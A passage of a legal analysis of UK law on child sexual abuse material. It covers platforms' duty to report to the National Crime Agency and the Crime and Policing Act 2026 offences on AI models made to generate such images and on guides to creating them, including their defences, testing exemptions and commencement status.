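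In their letter, the ministers attribute the ban to the government's strategy on violence against women and girls and to an amendment from Baroness Bertin, who had reviewed online pornography. They credit another peer, Baroness Owen, with raising the issue of people copying intimate images by taking screenshots. The letter does not mention the NCA. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), non-statutory guidance issued on 15 October, does not include the NCA in its list of police bodies either. It is addressed to chief officers of police and the chief constables of three specialist forces, but may also help other criminal justice agencies.

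Other parts of the package have been slower to take effect. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June as the date the whole Act takes effect, but legislation.gov.uk still marked the schedule on *Offences relating to semen-defaced images, intimate photographs or films and voyeurism* as prospective in July. That schedule contains the offences of taking and copying intimate images. The law firm also describes a duty on platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours.

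### What platforms must report to the NCA

Section 66 of the Online Safety Act requires online services to report child sexual exploitation and abuse to the NCA. It is unrelated to section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act. The duty took effect on 7 April 2026 for user-to-user services, where people can encounter what other users post or send. It will apply to search engines later.

According to Ofcom's *Duty to report child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content*, a platform based in the UK must report all the child abuse content it detects, except what it has already reported to an equivalent body abroad. A foreign platform within the Act's scope must report only content linked to the UK, for example through the location of the suspect or the victim. Small platforms are not exempt. The duty covers grooming as well as CSAM, and it applies to material that is legal elsewhere but criminal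 in the UK.

Platforms that already report all relevant material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house, can continue to do so. NCMEC passes UK cases to the NCA. Other platforms must register with the NCA's portal and follow the 2026 regulations, which Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act* summarises. Their reports must include details of the content, upload times, internet addresses and account data, and they must sort the reports into three priority levels with different deadlines. They must keep the content and user data for a year. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for failing to comply.

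The National Crime Agency (2026) tells companies that the portal accepts reports of no other type of crime. If the colleague in the example were 17, a platform that found the fake nude would have to report it to the NCA or an equivalent body, but this duty does not cover the image because she is 30.

The law requires ministers to consult the NCA before making the reporting regulations. The preamble to the October 2025 revocation regulations, which withdrew an earlier version of the rules, records that they did so. The agency also worked with the Home Office and Ofcom from 2022 to prepare for the system. This shows that the NCA was involved in how the duty works, but does not establish who first proposed it.

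Evidence on the likely workload is thin and mostly old. Thompson (2022), in *New reporting regime for online child sexual abuse content*, reports that in 2021 the NCA passed more than 20,000 industry reports to UK police, and that such reports led to over 6,500 arrests and helped safeguard more than 8,700 children. Neither Ofcom's guide nor the NCA's account of its role forecasts how many extra reports the portal will bring or how many staff will handle them. The increase may be modest, because the large American platforms will keep reporting through NCMEC. Much of any extra work will fall on local police forces.

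The duty also applies only to material that platforms detect, and does not require them to look for it. NCMEC's worldwide count of suspected incidents fell by 7 million in 2024. The minister Jess Phillips said the drop was partly attributed to the spread of end-to-end encryption (Parallel Parliament, *Offences against Children*, 2025).

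## The 2026 offences on AI models and paedophile manuals

The 2026 Act's offence on AI models followed pressure from the IWF and Baroness Kidron, an independent peer. She had sought such a law since 2024 and credited a police unit with alerting her to the problem. Neither that offence nor the wider one on paedophile manuals was in force in late August 2026, almost four months after Royal Assent.

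### How the proposal arose

Shortly before the government announced its plans, PoliticsHome's *Crime And Policing Bill Expected To Criminalise AI Models* reported that ministers were considering outlawing AI models made to produce CSAM, which were still legal. Kidron had already tried to outlaw them through an amendment to the previous government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. In April 2024 she told the Lords that she was "quite taken aback" that ministers had not adopted it. The bill lapsed with the general election that year, and Kidron raised the subject again in December, saying the models were "currently beyond the reach of the police".

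Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, announced the government's plans at the start of February 2025. Jacques (2025), in *New laws to crack down on AI-generated child sex abuse materials*, lists four measures for the coming Crime and Policing Bill:

- an offence covering AI tools designed to create CSAM, with a maximum of five years in prison
- an offence of possessing AI "paedophile manuals", with a maximum of three years
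- an offence of running websites where offenders share CSAM or advice on grooming, with a maximum of ten years
- a power for Border Force to make suspected offenders unlock their devices

Derek Ray-Hill, the IWF's interim chief executive, said the government had "adopted our recommendations". Kidron called the announcement a milestone and thanked "the specialist police unit that brought this to my attention", without naming it. Her thanks are good evidence that investigators helped start the campaign in the Lords, but weak evidence that the NCA did, because the agency is not a police force and police officers also investigate online abuse undercover.

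Jacques quotes three ministers, an MP, Kidron and three charities, but nobody from the NCA. The article also mentions warnings from "covert law enforcement officials" that people who run abuse sites teach others to manipulate AI tools. It does not identify these officials, but they could include NCA officers, since the agency had asked for an offence aimed at people who run such sites.

### What the model offence covers

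For England and Wales, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds the offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 46A. A person commits it by making or adapting a thing for use in creating CSA images or "facilitating the creation" of them. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing, which the Act calls a CSA image-generator.

As in the offence on nudification tools, a "thing" can be a program, data or a service. Because the definition also covers things that facilitate the creation of images, a file can qualify even if it can't produce images without other software. The word "service" covers a business that lets customers generate images without giving them a copy of the model. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister in the Lords, added the word at report stage. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Second Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026)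 records that the purpose was to make clear that a service could be a generator.

A "CSA image" is an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, or a prohibited image such as an obscene cartoon. The definition leaves out "excluded images", which are broadly images from films that the official classification body has approved. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone used the generator or that it ever produced an image, so someone who downloads one and never opens it can still be guilty.

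The maximum sentence is five years in prison. An offender who receives at least 12 months also goes on the sex offenders register. As with nudification tools, the offence covers British people and companies acting abroad, and directors can be liable along with their company. Trafficking victims cannot use the defence in the Modern Slavery Act 2015 for people compelled to commit crimes.

The prosecution must prove the offence, but under the Act a defendant who relies on any of the following defences must prove that defence, normally on the balance of probabilities.

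| Defence | Acts covered | What the defendant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested item | Possession | The generator arrived without any request by or for the defendant, who did not keep it for an unreasonable time |
| Lack of knowledge | Possession, supply, offering to supply | The defendant did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that it was a CSA image-generator |
| Work against crime | All | The defendant acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world |
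| Intelligence work | All | The defendant belonged to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ and was acting for the purposes of its functions |
| Online safety regulation | All | The defendant worked for Ofcom or assisted it, and was acting for the purposes of its online safety functions |

These defences do not mention the NCA, so its officers would rely on the one for work against crime. An officer who seizes a laptop containing a generator possesses the generator, and an undercover officer might offer to supply one to a suspect. The defence covers both acts, and also covers sending the file to a foreign police force for its own investigation. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge an officer doing this work, so the burden of proof should matter little to the agency.

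The defence is not limited to public officials, so an IWF analyst or a company's safety researcher could argue that they held a generator to prevent crime. However, they would have to prove it, and might not learn whether a court agreed until they were on trial.

### "Optimised" models and the wording of the Act

Ministers said the offence targets models "optimised" to create CSAM, but the offence itself does not use that word. The statutory phrase "made or adapted for use" is wider in one way, because it covers tools built for that purpose as well as existing models changed for it. The adaptation also need not improve the model, so one that produces poor images still qualifies.

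Section 46A does not specify how a court should decide what a thing was made or adapted for, whereas the separate offence on nudification tools uses the test of what a reasonable person would conclude from the circumstances. Courts would presumably look at evidence such as the file's name, how its maker advertised it, the material used to train it and messages between the people who exchanged it.

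A **fine-tuned model** is an existing model trained further for a narrower purpose. A model fine-tuned to produce abuse imagery is the clearest case of the offence. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet describes offenders selling such models for significant profits. The person who trains the model has adapted it, the seller supplies it and the buyer possesses it. Having made no images is not a defence for a buyer who knew what the file was for.

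A general-purpose model probably falls outside the offence, even if users can make it produce CSAM, because foreseeing misuse of a product is different from making it for that misuse. Someone who misuses it this way commits the older offence of making an indecent image, but that does not turn the original model into a CSA image-generator.

The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". This is a fair description of the policy, but the Act contains no exemption for developers as a group. A company that deliberately adapted a model to produce CSAM would be guilty. The Act also does not require the illegal use to be the model's only or main use. Prosecutors could therefore argue that a model sold for generating adult pornography was also adapted for CSAM, if they had evidence that its maker intended both uses.

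PoliticsHome had expected a broader law that would allow the prosecution of companies whose models and files people used to create abuse images. The government's statement to the outlet was already narrower, referring to tools "being optimised" for the purpose.

When a user uploads a generator to a **hosting site**, the site has the same kind of exemption as under the nudification offence if it did not know what the file was and acts promptly on finding out. The exemption does not apply if the user was acting under the site's authority or control. Section 46A does not require hosts to search for generators, so a site that never does may remain protected until someone reports a file. If staff receive a convincing report and leave the file up, the site loses the exemption and will struggle to claim that it had no reason for suspicion.

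The storage exemption should not protect a site that itself adapts a generator and runs it for paying visitors, because the site is then supplying its own service. Anyone who runs or moderates a site intending to facilitate child sexual abuse can also be charged with the separate offence in section 77, which carries up to ten years in prison. The exemptions are worded to state that the provider "does not commit an offence", without the words "to prove" that appear in the defences. This suggests that once a provider raises an exemption, the prosecution must disprove it.

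### Guides to making images

Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 bans possessing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. Its definition of abuse left out pseudo-photographs and prohibited images, so it covered a guide to photographing abuse but not a guide to generating a picture that looked exactly the same. According to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, one of the guides the IWF found in 2023 explained how to use existing abuse images to create new ones.

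Section 75 of the 2026 Act adds the words "or creating CSA images" to the offence and replaces the definition. The new definition includes any offence under section 1 of the Protection of Children Act 1978, without the exception for pseudo-photographs. It therefore covers advice on distributing AI-generated images as well as making them. The maximum sentence remains three years.

Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it an offence to possess a prohibited image but not to create one, so the new definition could not refer to an existing creation offence. Section 75 therefore adds "creating (anywhere) a prohibited image" to the list. As a result, a person can commit an offence by possessing instructions for creating such an image, even though someone who creates one commits an offence only by keeping it.

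A guide to building a tool for creating CSA images is very likely to count as guidance about creating them, especially if it also explains how to use the tool. Such guides are slightly harder to classify, though, because the new definition for England and Wales does not mention section 46A. It includes offences in the same part of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 only if they are against a person under 16, and making a tool may have no identifiable victim.

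Someone charged with possessing a manual has a defence if they can prove a legitimate reason for having it. The model offence has no such general defence. A journalist or academic could perhaps justify keeping a manual for research, but could defend possessing a model only if one of the narrower defences applied.

### Scotland and Northern Ireland

Section 73 creates the model offence for Northern Ireland, with the same five-year maximum. The amended manual offence applies in Northern Ireland as well as in England and Wales. Scotland has separate provisions for both offences. Section 74 creates the Scottish model offence, also with a five-year maximum, but defines a CSA image only as an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph. It excludes prohibited images because section 62 of the 2009 Act does not apply in Scotland. A tool made solely to produce obscene cartoons of children would therefore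 be a CSA image-generator in England but not in Scotland.

The older manual offence did not extend to Scotland, so section 76 creates a new one there with a maximum sentence of three years. It is wider than the English version because it expressly includes guidance on making or supplying a CSA image-generator, which removes the difficulty about instructions for building one. It also covers advice on committing many sexual offences against anyone under 18, whereas the equivalent English list is generally limited to offences against children under 16.

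### Testing and developers' duties

The AI model offence mostly does not cover general-purpose models. Ministers and a group of peers both wanted companies to check whether such models could produce CSAM, but they disagreed about whether the law should require these checks.

The government was concerned that honest testers risked prosecution, because a person who checks whether a model will produce CSAM may commit an offence if the model does so. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) describes the defence that ministers proposed on 12 November 2025 for designated bodies, which could include the IWF, AI developers and child protection organisations. Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, argued that it would allow companies to make AI systems "safe at the source". Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, said the change could be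 a vital step towards making products safe before release.

The Act contains a version of this defence. According to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, the Secretary of State can permit relevant organisations to possess CSA image-generators for an appropriate purpose, such as testing what the models can do. This power has no practical effect until ministers use it, and it does not require anyone to test models.

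Kidron and three other peers, Lord Russell, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Morgan, wanted a duty. Their amendment, set out in the list published by UK Parliament, would have required any provider of an online service to assess the likelihood of people using it to create CSA images. It gave large language models as one example of such a service. A provider that found a risk would have had to take the following steps:

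1. Report the risk within two working days, to Ofcom if the Online Safety Act regulated the service and to the NCA if it did not.
2. Agree within 14 days on steps to reduce and manage the risk.
3. Carry out those steps or face a penalty.

An unregulated provider that failed to agree or carry out the steps would have committed an offence. The NCA could have imposed a penalty with the same maximum as Ofcom's fines, £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, and repeated it if the offence continued.

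The peers pointed out in their explanatory statement that the bill banned specialised models but left people able to make CSAM with general ones. They noted that the government had agreed to allow companies to assess this risk, and they wanted to make the assessment compulsory. In February 2025, Jacques had quoted Rani Govender, policy manager at the children's charity NSPCC, making a similar call for thorough risk assessments before companies released AI products. The argument is strong, because a defence helps companies that already want to test their models but doesn't give careless companies a reason to start.

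The case for a duty was more convincing than the amendment. The amendment set no minimum level of risk, so almost any provider of an image generator might have had to report. It also penalised providers for failing to agree or carry out safety measures, but not expressly for failing to do the assessment, so a company that skipped the assessment might have been less exposed to penalties than one that did it and found a risk.

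The amendment would also have made the NCA act as a regulator. The agency already receives reports of abuse content that regulated platforms detect, but these concern suspected crimes. Under the amendment, its staff would have had to judge the safeguards on AI products and fine companies that refused to improve them. Many providers would probably have been abroad, where the agency might have struggled to collect a fine.

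The amendment did not become law. The proposed duty was numbered 46D, and the sections that the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts stop at 46C. The NCA does not appear to have taken a public position on the proposal, even though it would have given the agency a substantial new power. The peers may have chosen the NCA only because Ofcom had no authority over the companies concerned, so its inclusion is not evidence that it asked for the power.

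### What is in force

Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers in London and Edinburgh and a department in Belfast decide when the AI offences take effect. The offences did not begin at Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, or on 29 June, when a limited set of provisions began automatically and the first commencement regulations started some others.

| Section | Offence | Who can bring it into force |
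|---|---|---|
| 72 | CSA image-generators, England and Wales | The Secretary of State |
| 73 | CSA image-generators, Northern Ireland | The Department of Justice in Northern Ireland |
| 74 | CSA image-generators, Scotland | The Scottish Ministers |
| 75 | Paedophile manuals, England, Wales and Northern Ireland | The Secretary of State |
| 76 | Paedophile manuals, Scotland | The Scottish Ministers |
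| 77 | Online facilitation of child sexual abuse, whole UK | The Secretary of State |

On 25 August 2026 the official text still marked all six sections as prospective, meaning not yet in force. The government then published three more sets of commencement regulations for the Act. The first, on 27 August, started only one provision. The other two, SI 2026/960 on 4 September and SI 2026/1090 on 16 October, each started several. The offences for England and Wales may therefore have taken effect in the autumn, but the August marking is the latest clear evidence of their status.

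The position in Scotland is clearer. The Scottish Ministers' first commencement regulations, published on 26 November, bring other parts of the Act into force on 9 December, but not section 74 or 76.

There appear to be no public reports of charges under the model offence or the wider manual offence. Once the offences are in force, prosecutors will not be able to use them against someone who made a generator before then and no longer has it. They could charge someone who still has one, because possession continues for as long as the person keeps the file. Until the offences take effect, police can still investigate the images a model produces and any real abuse images its maker collected to train it.
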